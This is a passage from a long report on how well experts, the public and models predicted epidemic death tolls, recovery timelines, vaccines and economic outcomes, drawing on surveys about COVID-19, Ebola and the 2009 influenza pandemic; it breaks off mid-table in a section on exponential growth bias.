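To test the model properly, modellers would have to rerun the simulations with the isolation levels, starting size and detection rate that later evidence supports, and compare the results with the outbreak. Howerton and colleagues suggest the same for the Scenario Modeling Hub. This test would distinguish errors in the assumptions from errors in the model, but only if someone records during the outbreak how many patients are isolated and how soon.

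## How well experts and the public predicted the size of epidemics

An unconditional prediction of how many people will die by a given date is fairly easy to check against official counts, unlike a scenario projection. In spring 2020, several research teams asked experts and members of the public for such predictions about COVID-19. Other researchers have reviewed the predictions that scientists published during earlier epidemics.

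### British experts and laypeople in April 2020

In the most detailed comparison, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 experts and 2,086 laypeople in the UK the same four questions. Participants answered between 7 and 12 April 2020, about two weeks into Britain's first lockdown, except for a handful of experts who answered later. Most of the experts were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. For each question, participants gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

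| By 31 December 2020 | Outcome | Median expert | Median layperson | Experts whose interval held the outcome | Laypeople whose interval held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

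Experts and the public both greatly underestimated deaths. The median expert guess was too low by a factor of 2.5, and the median public guess by a factor of almost 4. Experts predicted infections much better than the public, whose median guess was too low by a factor of 25.

Laypeople were far too pessimistic, however, about how deadly the virus was. Their median guess for the worldwide death rate was eleven times the estimated rate. They expected an epidemic that was much smaller than the real one and much deadlier for those infected, and the two errors partly cancelled out. If 250,000 people catch a virus that kills 40 in every 1,000, 10,000 die, which is too low by a factor of 7.5. With the right death rate, the figure would have been too low by a factor of 25. The public's errors about both spread and severity therefore can't be seen from its guesses about deaths alone. The experts may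 have done better on severity simply because they had seen early estimates of the death rate, as Recchia and colleagues point out.

About three in four of the intervals should have contained the outcome. Across the four questions, 44% of the experts' intervals and 12% of the laypeople's did, according to CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's*, a news report on the study. The median expert gave intervals that contained two of the four outcomes, and the median layperson gave none that did. Skill with numbers explains only a little of this gap. Among the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test, 16% gave an interval that contained the death toll.

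Everyone was predicting the same four numbers, so these percentages are weaker evidence than hundreds of separate tests would be, and one surprising outcome can make most of a group miss at once. The four outcomes also depend on one another. Recchia and colleagues estimated the number of infections by dividing the death toll by an estimated British death rate, and they used that same rate as the answer to the last question. Asking for a best guess first probably narrowed the intervals as well, because people tend to stay close to a guess they have just made. The team recruited its experts through social media and gave them little incentive to be careful, so scientists who advised the government may have done better or worse.

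Combining the experts' answers helped. Recchia and colleagues merged the intervals into a linear pool and scored it with the *continuous ranked probability score*, which is lower when more of the probability lies near the outcome. The score for a single-number forecast is its distance from the outcome, so a prediction of exactly 30,000 deaths would have scored 45,346. The experts' pool scored 24,301 because it also included the minority who expected many more deaths. The pool of the most numerate laypeople scored 31,301.

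### Other surveys of the public

Underestimates were even larger a few weeks earlier. In mid-March 2020, the psychologist Andreas Glöckner and his colleagues asked people in Germany how many people in the country would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. According to Recchia and colleagues, the death toll passed the median estimate 16 days later.

Rieger (2020), in *East Asia's success against COVID-19*, asked a similar question several times between March and October, mostly to students at German universities. In late March, the median prediction for the whole year was 3,000 deaths. It rose to 15,000 in April and 20,000 in May, then fell to 10,000 in June, when there were few new cases. In October it was barely higher, although Germany had already recorded more than 9,000 deaths and cases were growing exponentially again. Germany ended the year with 34,194 deaths. Respondents agreed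 more closely with one another as the year went on, but this did not mean that their predictions were becoming more accurate.

Part of the problem was that people did not know the current numbers. In late November, Rieger asked how many people had died of COVID-19 in several countries that month. For Germany, the median answer was 1,000, but the correct number was 6,240. For China and Taiwan, the median was 100, though neither had recorded any deaths.

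Medical training helped only slightly. For *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Cheese and Coulton surveyed 823 British adults, including 99 doctors and nurses, between 18 and 20 March 2020. They asked how many people would die in Britain in total and offered six ranges as answers. Although *Report 9* had appeared two days before the survey opened, 53% of the health workers and 62% of the others chose fewer than 10,000. Cheese and Coulton compared the answers with the 47,000 deaths that Britain had reported by early November, and found that 37% of the health workers and 27% of the others had chosen the right range. But the question had no end date, and only 9% of the health workers and 8% of the others chose the range that included the pandemic's eventual toll of more than 200,000. The sample does not represent the country, because respondents passed the questionnaire on to one another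 through WhatsApp and email, and nearly three-quarters were under 40.

In all these surveys, people predicted a count or chose a range of counts, and their answers were too low. When researchers asked for percentages, the answers tended to be too high. *Perceived risks of COVID-19 in early phase of the pandemic* describes a survey of 5,783 Germans between April and July 2020, who on average gave themselves a 26% chance of a life-threatening case of COVID-19 within a year. Only about 2% of Germans had tested positive by the end of 2020. *Public information needs and preferences on COVID-19* reports on another German survey, which asked people what share of the population would have tested positive by the end of 2020. The mean answer was 12.7%, about six times too high. The mean overstates the typical error because a minority gave very high answers. Of the 582 people who gave a number, 48%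 said 3% or less and 17% said more than 25%.

By comparison, the 250,000 infections that British laypeople expected are less than 0.4% of the UK's population. The surveys covered different countries and asked about different things, so they cannot prove that the question format caused the difference. But they make it risky to call the public optimistic based on its guesses about death tolls.

### Ebola in West Africa

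The Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea in late 2013 and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone caused more than 28,000 reported cases and 11,000 deaths. *Forecasting efforts from prior epidemics and COVID-19 predictions* (Nadella, Swaminathan and Subramanian, 2020) collected 35 predictions of its death toll from 17 studies and found that 25 were too high and 10 were too low. The worst prediction, for Liberia, was 96 times the actual toll of about 4,800.

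Only 13 of the 35 predictions (37%) fell between 50% and 150% of the actual number of deaths. This range is more lenient towards low predictions, because it includes half the actual number but not double it. The median prediction by British experts in April 2020 was still too low to fall within it, at 40% of the COVID-19 death toll.

Many of the Ebola figures were projections for scenarios that did not occur. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) examined 22 models that assumed no response beyond the measures already in place, and 18 of them predicted too many cases. The worst-case predictions in Nadella and colleagues' collection assumed no interventions at all, and 11 of the 12 were too high. Four of the seven best-case predictions also exceeded the actual toll, which is harder to excuse because they assumed that health workers would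 carry out every planned intervention.

Problems with the data may account for some of these misses. Only three of the 17 studies had predicted deaths. For the others, Nadella and colleagues multiplied the predicted cases by the death rate that each study had estimated, or by 50% if it gave none. At 50%, a perfect forecast of 28,000 cases becomes 14,000 deaths, about a quarter more than the official count. *Assessing the Direct Effects of the Ebola Outbreak on Life Expectancy* explains that the official count was itself too low, because officials never recorded what happened to many patients. Both problems make the predictions look more pessimistic than they were, though neither is nearly large enough to explain a 96-fold error.

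Exponential growth explains more of the error. Chretien and colleagues found that the average percentage error rose by 29% with each additional week ahead. If that rate compounds, a forecast eleven weeks ahead has about thirteen times the error of a forecast one week ahead. Models that limited growth, for instance by letting transmission decline over time, had errors about 90% smaller. Forecasts also improved as the epidemic went on, though those for the next few weeks were reasonable from the start.

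### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In April 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States. Britain's existing plan for an influenza pandemic had a worst case of 750,000 additional deaths. By the summer, according to *The novel influenza A (H1N1) virus pandemic*, the Department of Health estimated that 30% of the population would catch the new virus and fall ill, and that 0.1% to 0.35% of those would die. In a country of 62 million people, that meant 19,000 to 65,000 deaths.

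The official review, by Hine (2010), in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, gives the number of known deaths as 457 by 18 March 2010. About 800,000 people had fallen ill, Williams (2010) reported in the magazine Public Finance. With those two numbers, one can see where the planning figures went wrong:

| | Planning, lower figure | Planning, upper figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population ill | 30% | 30% | 1.3% |
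| Deaths per 100,000 people ill | 100 | 350 | 57 |
| Deaths | 19,000 | 65,000 | 457 |

The planners' upper figure was 142 times the known death toll. Most of the gap arose because they had assumed that 23 times as many people would fall ill as actually did, and the rest because the upper figure implied a death rate among the ill about six times the actual one. Before the pandemic was over, *Mortality from pandemic A/H1N1 2009 influenza* (Donaldson, Rutter and Ellis, 2009) put the death rate in England at 26 per 100,000 cases, with a range of 11 to 66 because the number of cases was uncertain. Even the top of that range is below the lowest death rate the planners had assumed.

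The warning of 65,000 deaths was a reasonable worst case, not a forecast, though newspapers later described it as far too pessimistic. According to *Science and policy in extremis*, the reasonable worst case played an important part in the British response. The lower figure of 19,000 is harder to defend, because the known toll was about one-fortieth of it. The planners did not present 19,000 to 65,000 as a prediction interval, but a reader could easily have taken it for the plausible range.

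*Why Was the 2009 Influenza Pandemic in England So Small?* (Kubiak and McLean, 2012) reconciled the early estimates with the outcome using blood samples, which reveal past infections that no doctor recorded. It found that early estimates of how fast the virus spread were roughly right. But many people, especially those over 45, were immune before the virus arrived, and there were about 19 infections for every reported case, so the virus was running out of people to infect while the official count was still small. In March 2020, by contrast, unrecorded infections made COVID-19 forecasts too low.

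Kubiak and McLean also asked when someone could have noticed this. Case numbers gave no sign of it before schools closed in late July, as they were still growing exponentially. The first clear sign came in the autumn, when the second wave grew much more slowly than the first. Hine likewise concluded that ministers had expected too much of modelling in the early phase, when there was too little data to make it reliable, and that modelling became "extremely accurate" later.

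American forecasters, by contrast, underestimated the same pandemic. Nadella and colleagues found two studies that predicted 2,000 to 2,500 American cases by June 2009. The actual number was about 100,000.

### Errors in both directions, ranges too narrow

Predictions have been too high for some epidemics and too low for others, so readers cannot correct for the error by always adjusting in the same direction. Someone who had concluded from Ebola and from Britain's swine flu figures that experts exaggerate might have halved the median expert's prediction of 30,000 British COVID-19 deaths and arrived at a number that was too low by a factor of five.

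However, forecasters in all three epidemics gave ranges that were too narrow. The evidence is most direct for COVID-19, where researchers asked for intervals and checked them. For swine flu, it consists of a few published ranges, such as the American one of 2,000 to 2,500 cases. For Ebola, it is partly indirect. Chretien and colleagues compared 16 estimates of *R*₀ and found that the intervals were about 85% narrower when modellers had used running totals of cases instead of, for example, weekly counts. Each running total includes all earlier cases, so a model that treats every total as new information produces intervals that are far too narrow. The best-case predictions that exceeded the actual toll are further evidence, since a range from best case to worst case should have included what happened.

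Experts in other fields are overconfident in the same way. Recchia and colleagues cite Lin and Bier's analysis of about 5,000 intervals that professionals in many fields gave for questions in their own specialty. The intervals should have contained the true value 90% of the time, but the average was lower in all 27 underlying studies.

In the British survey, half of the experts' guesses about deaths were wrong by a factor of more than 2.5. An expert who guessed 30,000 would therefore have needed a range of about 12,000 to 75,000 for a 50% interval, and a wider one for the 75% interval that the question asked for. This only illustrates how much wider the ranges needed to be, because the calculation uses hindsight and a single outcome.

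Very wide ranges also have drawbacks. In 2002 a team led by Neil Ferguson estimated how many people would die of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the human form of mad cow disease, after eating infected beef. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* gives the estimate's 95% interval as 50 to 50,000 deaths. The recorded toll was 177. The interval contained the outcome, but Nadella and colleagues still list the 50,000 among "drastic overpredictions". A thousandfold range also does little to help a health department decide how much to prepare.

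Some groups of amateurs have made forecasts that were both informative and well calibrated. In early May 2020, when McAndrew and Reich's experts gave an 80% interval of 118,000 to 1.2 million American deaths for the year, users of Metaculus gave one of 120,000 to 460,000, according to Recchia and colleagues. Both intervals contained the outcome, and the amateurs' was less than a third as wide. One question is weak evidence, but *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes a much longer test, in which 562 volunteers competed over 15 months to answer 61 questions about outbreaks of 19 diseases. Their combined forecasts were well calibrated and beat those of every individual participant. These volunteers could practise on many questions, each with only three or four possible answers on average, whereas the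 people in the British and German surveys had to estimate a number for an entire year.

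## How expectations of recovery compared with what happened

Researchers can compare a predicted death toll with an official count. Predictions about the return to normal life are harder to judge, because people disagree about what normal means and when a pandemic has ended. Recovery from COVID-19 came sooner than most people expected by some measures, but by others it took years longer or has yet to happen.

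### When a pandemic is over

WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023, three years and three months after declaring it. That decision was about international coordination, and the virus continued to spread. Scientists more often ask whether a disease has become *endemic*, meaning that it circulates at a roughly constant level from year to year, with occasional flare-ups. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, compares the start of a pandemic to a forest fire that suddenly gets out of control. In *COVID is still here. Is the pandemic?*, a 2026 CIDRAP interview, he said that the end is much harder to identify, but that COVID-19 had by then settled into a more routine cycle.

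Most other people judge by their own lives. In June 2021, 54% of American adults told the polling company Gallup that the virus was disrupting their lives "not much" or "not at all". Yet only 15% said that life was completely back to normal, according to Gallup's *Three in 10 Americans Think Pandemic Is Over in U.S* (2021). By February 2025 the second figure had risen to 47%, and another 40% expected never to get back to normal, Gallup found. The possible end dates for the United States are therefore years apart:

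| Meaning of "over" | When it happened in the United States |
|---|---|
| Economic output back at its earlier level | First half of 2021 |
| Restrictions lifted in most states | By June 2021 |
| Most people's lives little disrupted | June 2021 |
| Unemployment almost back to its earlier rate | End of 2021 |
| WHO ends the emergency | May 2023 |
| Most people say the pandemic is over | By June 2023 |
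| Most people say life is completely back to normal | Not by February 2025 |

A prediction in late 2020 that the pandemic would be over by the middle of 2021 was right by the first three measures and wrong by the other four. Falling deaths would have been a misleading sign, because American deaths dropped to a few hundred a day in early July 2021 but rose to about 2,000 a day that September and higher the following winter.

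Whether people say the pandemic is over also depends on how a pollster asks. In 2025 Gallup offered two answers, and 59% of Americans said it was over. A YouGov poll with more choices found that 51% thought COVID-19 was no longer a pandemic, 21% thought it still was but would eventually stop being one, and 19% thought it would never end.

### The receding end date

From March 2020, Gallup repeatedly asked Americans how long the disruption to travel, school, work and public events would last. The table shows the share who expected it to end within a few weeks or months, and the median answer.

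| Survey | Within a few months | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 March 2020 | 87% | A few more months |
| 30 March–2 April 2020 | 78% | A few more months |
| 18–24 May 2020 | 47% | Until the end of 2020 |
| Late August 2020 | 21% | Into 2021 |
| 16–29 November 2020 | 13% | Until mid-2021 |
| 25–31 January 2021 | 10% | Beyond mid-2021 |
| 14–20 June 2021 | 47% | Until the end of 2021 |
| 19–26 July 2021 | 17% | Until the end of 2021 |
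| 18–24 October 2021 | 21% | Until the end of 2022 |

The expected end date thus slipped by more than two years in nineteen months. Gallup found that the share expecting only "a few more weeks" of disruption fell from 37% to 19% between the first two surveys, which were less than three weeks apart. In other polling, reported by Good Morning America, 44% of Americans whose routines had changed expected in early April to be back to normal by 1 June, but only 31% did later that month.

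These early predictions were too optimistic. Gallup (2021) found that in February 2021, eleven months after the first survey, 70% of Americans still reported a great deal or a fair amount of disruption in their lives. The predicted end date moved later at times, but from September to December 2020 the median answer stayed at mid-2021. In June 2021 most people did report little disruption to their own lives, so by that measure the public's predictions in the autumn of 2020 were about right.

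By October 2021 the public may have become too pessimistic. In Gallup's *Americans More Optimistic About Pandemic's Trajectory* (2021), 79% of respondents expected the disruption to continue through the end of 2022 or longer. The last states to require masks indoors dropped the rule in March 2022, and the federal requirement on planes and trains ended in April. Respondents who took "disruption" to mean official restrictions were wrong by more than eight months, but those who took it to mean WHO's declared emergency were right, because it lasted into 2023.

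The answers Gallup offered influenced these results, so small changes in the percentages mean little. In February 2021, 38% of respondents chose "through the first half of 2021" and 8% chose "a few more months". In March, Gallup replaced "through the first half of 2021" with "through the end of 2021", and the share choosing "a few more months" rose to 33%. Some people had probably become more hopeful as vaccination progressed, but others switched because their preferred answer was no longer offered.

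Expectations also followed the news. In June 2021, 89% of Americans thought the situation was improving, and Axios (2021) reported a poll under the headline "America says goodbye to the pandemic". The more contagious Delta variant then spread across the country. Within a month, according to Gallup (2021), the share who saw improvement fell to 40%, and the share expecting disruption to last into 2022 rose from 17% to 42%.

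### Testing the public's predictions for their own lives

Ipsos polls provide a more direct test, because Ipsos asked people both when they expected to return to "something like your normal, pre-COVID life" and whether they already had. In the first poll, at the end of January 2021, 26% said they already had or would within six months, and another 35% expected to within a year, for a total of 61%. In early January 2022, during the Omicron wave, only 15% said they had returned to normal.

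The poll of May 2021 gives a similar result without relying on January 2022, which may have been an unusually bad month. In that poll, 79% of respondents had already returned to normal or expected to within a year. Thirteen months later, in June 2022, the share who had was 42%, as Townhall (2022) reported. Americans were therefore too optimistic about their own lives even after more than a year with the virus, when vaccines were widely available.

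Many people realized they had been too optimistic about recovery when Delta arrived. The share who thought a return to normal was more than a year away fell from 30% in January 2021 to 9% in June, then rose back to 30% in October, according to the Miami Herald.

Americans made much more cautious predictions in another survey from early 2021. In the World Economic Forum's *COVID-19* (2021), 57% said life would take a year or more to return to the way it was before the pandemic. In the Ipsos polls, 30% expected it to take more than a year in January and 13% in May. The World Economic Forum's "the way it was before" is a stricter standard than Ipsos's "something like normal", and "a year or more" includes people who expected exactly one year. The majority was right by the stricter standard, since fewer than half of Americans said they were completely back to normal even in 2025.

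Expectations outside the United States were also fairly hopeful. Ipsos' *Expectations about when life will return to pre-COVID normal vary widely* (2021) found that 59% of adults across 30 countries expected something like their normal lives within a year, while 10% thought it would take more than three years and 8% thought it would never happen. A year later, the World Economic Forum's *Public Thinks COVID-19 Is Here to Stay, Global Survey Finds* (2022) reported that people in 30 countries widely believed the virus would never stop spreading. People could hold both views, since normal life can resume while a virus still circulates.

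### What epidemiologists expected of daily life

Epidemiologists were more cautious than the public in 2020. For *When 511 Epidemiologists Expect to Fly, Hug and Do 18 Other Everyday Activities Again*, in the New York Times, Sanger-Katz, Miller and Bui (2020) asked epidemiologists in the last week of May when they themselves expected to resume 20 activities. Of those surveyed, 64% expected to wait more than a year before attending a concert, play or sporting event, and 52% expected to wait that long before they stopped routinely wearing a mask, but 56% expected to take a holiday within driving distance that summer. In Gallup's survey of the same month, only 23% of the public expected disruption to last beyond the end of the year.

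The comparison makes the epidemiologists look slightly better at forecasting than they were. They were predicting their own behaviour, which they could control, and more than 70% of them had someone at high risk in their household. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part. Another 301 objected in a letter that the survey's questions were only about calendar time, although their decisions would depend on treatments, testing and infection rates. In effect, they wanted to give scenario projections instead of the forecasts the newspaper had requested.

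Some of the participants were still too optimistic. Six months later, the newspaper asked 700 epidemiologists which of 23 activities they had done in the previous month. The only three that a majority had done were running errands, bringing in the mail without precautions and meeting friends outdoors. Rachel Widome of the University of Minnesota said that she had expected things to be better by then and had been "very wrong", according to NZ Herald's *How 700 epidemiologists are living now, and what they think is next*. The second survey only partly tested the first, because many of the first survey's predictions covered a whole year and people rarely take a holiday or see a doctor every month.

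The third survey, of 723 epidemiologists between 28 April and 10 May 2021, asked about specific events. Becker's Hospital Review's *723 epidemiologists on how the pandemic will end in the US* lists most of the answers, and The Japan Times (2021) gives those about masks:

| Prediction in spring 2021 | Share who agreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safe outdoor gatherings on 4 July likely | 85% | Cases were near their lowest since March 2020 |
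| Full reopening of schools in the autumn likely | 86% | Almost all schools opened, with some temporary closures |
| Safe indoor gatherings over the winter holidays likely | 90% | Omicron was spreading fast, and cases soon reached a record |
| Masks needed in indoor public places for at least another year | 80% | Official advice changed three times within ten months |
| Low-level spread in 2026, similar to influenza | 87% | Broadly correct |

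Of the epidemiologists' predictions for 2021, the one with the most support, about the safety of Christmas dinner, was the least accurate. However, its wording is too vague to judge it firmly, because a family with recent vaccinations and negative tests might reasonably have called the dinner safe. The epidemiologists also chose between phrases such as "somewhat likely" and "very likely", which can't be scored the way probabilities can.

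Judged by official advice, the 80% were too pessimistic about masks by a few months at most. Their prediction seemed to fail almost immediately, when the CDC announced on 13 May 2021 that fully vaccinated people no longer needed masks in most places. But in late July it again advised them to wear masks indoors wherever transmission was high, and in February 2022 it relaxed the advice for most of the country. If "needed" meant what the epidemiologists considered prudent, the CDC's advice can't show that they were wrong.

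### An endemic virus and the hope of herd immunity

Experts predicted the virus's long-term future much better than the timing of recovery. Around the end of January 2020, when the world had just passed 10,000 cases, specialists already agreed that nobody would contain the outbreak, according to KQED's *Three potential futures for the coronavirus and us*. They thought the virus was more likely to return every year, like seasonal influenza, than to become another common cold. One exception was the infectious-disease physician Peter Chin-Hong, who recalls in Healio's *This is gonna be bad* (2022) that he expected the virus to be "stamped out in a few months", at least in some regions.

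In January 2021, Nature asked more than 100 immunologists, virologists and infectious-disease researchers about the coronavirus's future. Almost 90% expected it to become endemic, and more than 70% thought it would persist partly because it would evolve to escape immunity, according to Scientific American's *The Coronavirus Is Here to Stay*, a reprint of Nature's article. Both predictions were correct, and the researchers made the second before Delta and Omicron spread. More than a third also thought that some regions could eliminate the virus while it circulated elsewhere. Several places did so for a time, but even those with the strictest controls, such as Western Australia and China, gave up in 2022.

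Predictions about *herd immunity* were too optimistic. Herd immunity exists when so many people are immune that each case infects fewer than one other person on average, and infections decline without further restrictions. In late 2020 Moncef Slaoui, who led the American vaccine programme, said the United States might reach it by early summer. Most scientists then thought it would require about 70% of the population to be immune.

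A simple formula gives the share of people who must be vaccinated if nobody has immunity from infection:

share = (1 − 1/*R*₀) / *e*,

where *e* is the proportion of transmission that the vaccine blocks. For an *R*₀ of 2.5 and a vaccine that blocks 90%, the share is 67%. This matches an estimate by Alexandra Hogan of Imperial College London and her colleagues for a world without social distancing. Delta's *R*₀ was about 5, which raises the share to 89%. If the vaccine blocks only 70% of Delta's transmission, the formula gives 114%, so vaccinating everyone would not be enough.

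The Nature article warned that a new variant or a less effective vaccine would raise the threshold for herd immunity, and this happened. The prediction of herd immunity failed mainly because vaccines' protection against infection faded and variants partly evaded it, though vaccines continued to prevent many deaths.

Some scientists had already doubted that vaccines would be enough. In March 2021, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported one expert's view that it was a "delusion" to think all would be well if enough people got vaccinated. Others were too pessimistic. Many feared a double surge of COVID-19 and influenza in the winter of 2020–2021, but The Hospitalist notes that it never came, partly because people wore masks.

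### Vaccines came early

Most predictions of when a vaccine would be available were too pessimistic. On 11 February 2020, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the first one could be ready in 18 months, or by August 2021. In March, Anthony Fauci estimated a year to a year and a half. Several vaccine specialists thought even this was unrealistic, because the fastest vaccine developed until then, for mumps, had taken about four years. In May, President Trump predicted a vaccine by the end of the year, which many experts doubted. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the United States followed nine days later, ten months after Tedros spoke.

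Predictions about vaccine delivery were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. The American government aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but only about 3 million received a dose. Gallup (2021) reported that in January officials revised their predictions and expected widespread vaccination by late summer or early autumn. That proved too pessimistic, since nearly two-thirds of adults had received at least one dose by mid-June. President Joe Biden's target of 70% by 4 July was too optimistic by about a month.

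The share of Americans who expected the disruption to last beyond mid-2021 rose from 33% in December to 53% in January, despite the first vaccine authorisation. Dissatisfaction with the slow start to vaccination probably contributed. Among people who were very dissatisfied with the programme, 68% expected disruption beyond mid-2021, compared with 42% of those who were very satisfied.

### Forecasts of the economic recovery

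Economists in 2020 greatly underestimated how fast the American economy would recover. In June the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that output would shrink by 8% that year and grow by 4.5% the next. Output actually fell by about 2% and then grew by about 6%. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for lawmakers, was also too pessimistic:

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
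|---|---|---|
| IMF, June 2020: output in 2021 compared with 2019 | 4% lower | About 4% higher |
| CBO, July 2020: output back at its earlier level | Mid-2022 | First half of 2021 |
| CBO, July 2020: unemployment in late 2021 | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| CBO, February 2021: unemployment in late 2021 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| CBO, February 2021: number of people in work back at its earlier level | 2024 | Summer of 2022 |

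The IMF became more pessimistic just as the recovery began. In April 2020 it expected world output to fall by 3% that year, which was close to the eventual result. In June it forecast a fall of 4.9%.

The CBO's numbers were partly scenario projections, because the law requires it to assume that Congress will not change taxes or spending. Congress then passed relief packages worth about $900 billion in December 2020 and $1.9 trillion in March 2021. The CBO's February 2021 forecast included only the first package, and its error for unemployment was a third as large as that of the July 2020 forecast. New laws therefore explain some of the original error, but the CBO also had seven more months of data by February, so it is unclear how much of the error they explain.

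The public was also pessimistic about the economy. In the American survey from early 2021, eight in ten respondents thought the job market would take one to two years to recover. The unemployment rate, which had jumped from 3.8% to 14.4% in the spring of 2020, was almost back to its earlier level by the end of 2021, according to KSL's *COVID's 5th anniversary*. The number of people in work did not recover until the summer of 2022, which fits the public's prediction. The accuracy of that prediction again depends on how recovery is defined.

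In August 2021, about three-quarters of adults across 29 countries thought their country's economy would need at least two more years to recover, according to Ipsos' *Citizens don't expect national economies to recover anytime soon* (2021). American output had already passed its pre-pandemic level, and the euro area's did so by the end of that year, though respondents may have been thinking of their own finances. Economists, by contrast, were too optimistic about prices. In June 2021, the median policymaker at the US Federal Reserve expected inflation of 2.1% in 2022, but it was nearly 6%.

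### Social scientists against laypeople and simple models

Some researchers asked how society would change. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues, in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments* (2023), first examined what psychologists had told the press in spring 2020. They found 719 statements by 213 scientists. About 28% were predictions, 27% were outside the scientist's own field, and 47% came with no justification.

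In April and early May 2020, Hutcherson and colleagues asked 717 scientists, most of them psychologists, how much depression, loneliness, political polarisation and other aspects of American life would change over the next six months, one year and two years. In the first week of May, 394 American laypeople answered the same questions. The team later compared the predictions with national surveys and official statistics, and counted a prediction as correct if the change went in the predicted direction.

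After six months the scientists were right 50.5% of the time, no better than someone who gives equal odds to a rise and a fall. The average hides large differences between topics:

| Change over six months | Scientists who predicted the right direction |
|---|---|
| Depression | 89% |
| Political polarisation | 73% |
| Trust in other people | 61% |
| Charitable giving | 59% |
| Violent crime | 54% |
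| Traditional values | 50% |
| Concern about climate change | 42% |
| Individualism | 35% |
| Loneliness | 17% |
| Life satisfaction | 13% |

Most scientists wrongly expected life satisfaction to fall. Their baseline was April 2020, when the shock had already arrived, so they underestimated how soon people would begin to recover. Depression did rise over the first six months, but only 9% of the scientists correctly predicted the direction of change after a year, which suggests that most mistakenly expected the increase to last.

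After a year, average accuracy across all topics was 35%, well below chance. But Hutcherson and colleagues had data on only five outcomes by then, and different topics might have produced a much better or worse average.

The scientists did no better than laypeople, and specialists had no advantage on their own topics. The data were 95 times as probable under a statistical model with no difference between scientists and laypeople as under one with a difference. Unpredictable events might explain this, so the team asked new groups in the autumn of 2020 to estimate the changes of the *previous* six months. Scientists were right 51.9% of the time, so much of their difficulty came from not knowing what had already happened, as with the Germans who misjudged their country's current death toll.

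The surveys took only a few minutes, and experts might do better with data and time to think. Igor Grossmann, a co-author of the study, tested this with the Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists. Teams received three years of data on topics such as prejudice, polarisation and life satisfaction, and predicted each month of the following year. UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* summarises the results, published in 2023. The benchmark was the average performance of three simple methods: a randomised forecast, the historical average and a straight-line trend.

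In the first tournament, which began in May 2020, 86 teams did worse than the benchmark on 9 of 12 topics. They were also no more accurate than about 800 laypeople who saw the same data. In a second tournament six months later, 120 teams had newer data and did worse than the benchmark on 8 of 12 topics. The best teams in the first tournament usually did not repeat their success, much as the rankings of COVID-19 models were unstable.

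Teams did better if they used data, kept their models simple and had a member who had published on the topic. Confidence in their own expertise did not help. About 80% of participants had never made forecasts before, so the tournaments mainly tested how well people could forecast using their knowledge of society, without training in forecasting.

### Who was too hopeful, and about what

The common claim that people were too hopeful about recovery is only partly true. The American public was too hopeful in the spring of 2020, and again in the spring of 2021 when people predicted their own return to normal, as were scientists who expected herd immunity in 2021. But even experts were too pessimistic about the first vaccine, output and employment, and most psychologists' predictions about life satisfaction were not too hopeful.

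In May 2020, Gallup found that 72% of Republicans expected the disruption to end within a few months, compared with 31% of Democrats. Democrats' expectations were closer to what happened nationally, since about 70% of Americans still reported substantial disruption at the end of the year. But Republicans returned to normal sooner. By June 2021, 57% of them considered the pandemic over, compared with 4% of Democrats, and in 2025 they were still more likely to say that their lives were completely back to normal (58% against 42%). People who expect a short disruption may resume their habits earlier, which would make their prediction partly true for them.

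Past pandemics would have been a better guide to the duration than the public's first impressions. The epidemiologist Lone Simonsen told Fortune (2021) that the five well-documented influenza pandemics of the previous 130 years had lasted two or three years on average, and the longest had lasted five years. A forecaster who applied that average in March 2020 would have expected the pandemic to end between March 2022 and March 2023, a little before WHO ended the emergency. Five influenza pandemics are a small sample, and the coronavirus could have behaved differently. Specialists who relied on the even longer record of past vaccines were misled, because this time governments paid for production before the trials had finished and researchers could build on earlier work on related coronaviruses.

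## Why predictions lean too low or too high

Predictions about epidemics and recovery have erred in both directions, sometimes during the same few months. Some causes make predictions too low, others make them too high, and the most common fault in forecasting models does both within a single wave.

### Treating exponential growth as a straight line

If cases double every 3 days, they increase 32-fold in 15 days. Many people instead expect cases to rise by the same number every 3 days, which would give only a sixfold increase. Psychologists call this mistake *exponential growth bias*. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments that tested for it among Americans in the second half of March 2020, when cases were growing very fast.

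In the first experiment, participants guessed the total number of American cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. These numbers had already been in the news, so participants were misjudging the recent past as well as the future.

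In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants that many people wrongly assume linear growth, and told them that cases were doubling every three days. These participants' guesses curved upwards more than the control group's but still fell short of the real numbers. The control group was not told the doubling time, so that information alone may explain the improvement.

The third experiment avoided this problem by giving everyone the current count and the doubling time. Participants who estimated the number of cases every three days up to day 15 gave final estimates 173% higher than those who guessed the day 15 number directly. In both experiments, the participants who received help also supported social distancing more. Lammers and colleagues measured this support straight away, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted or changed what people did.

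The way a forecaster describes growth also matters. *Intuition and exponential growth* compared daily growth rates with doubling times. The correct answers correspond to 974 cases that grow for 30 days:

| Question | Median guess | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
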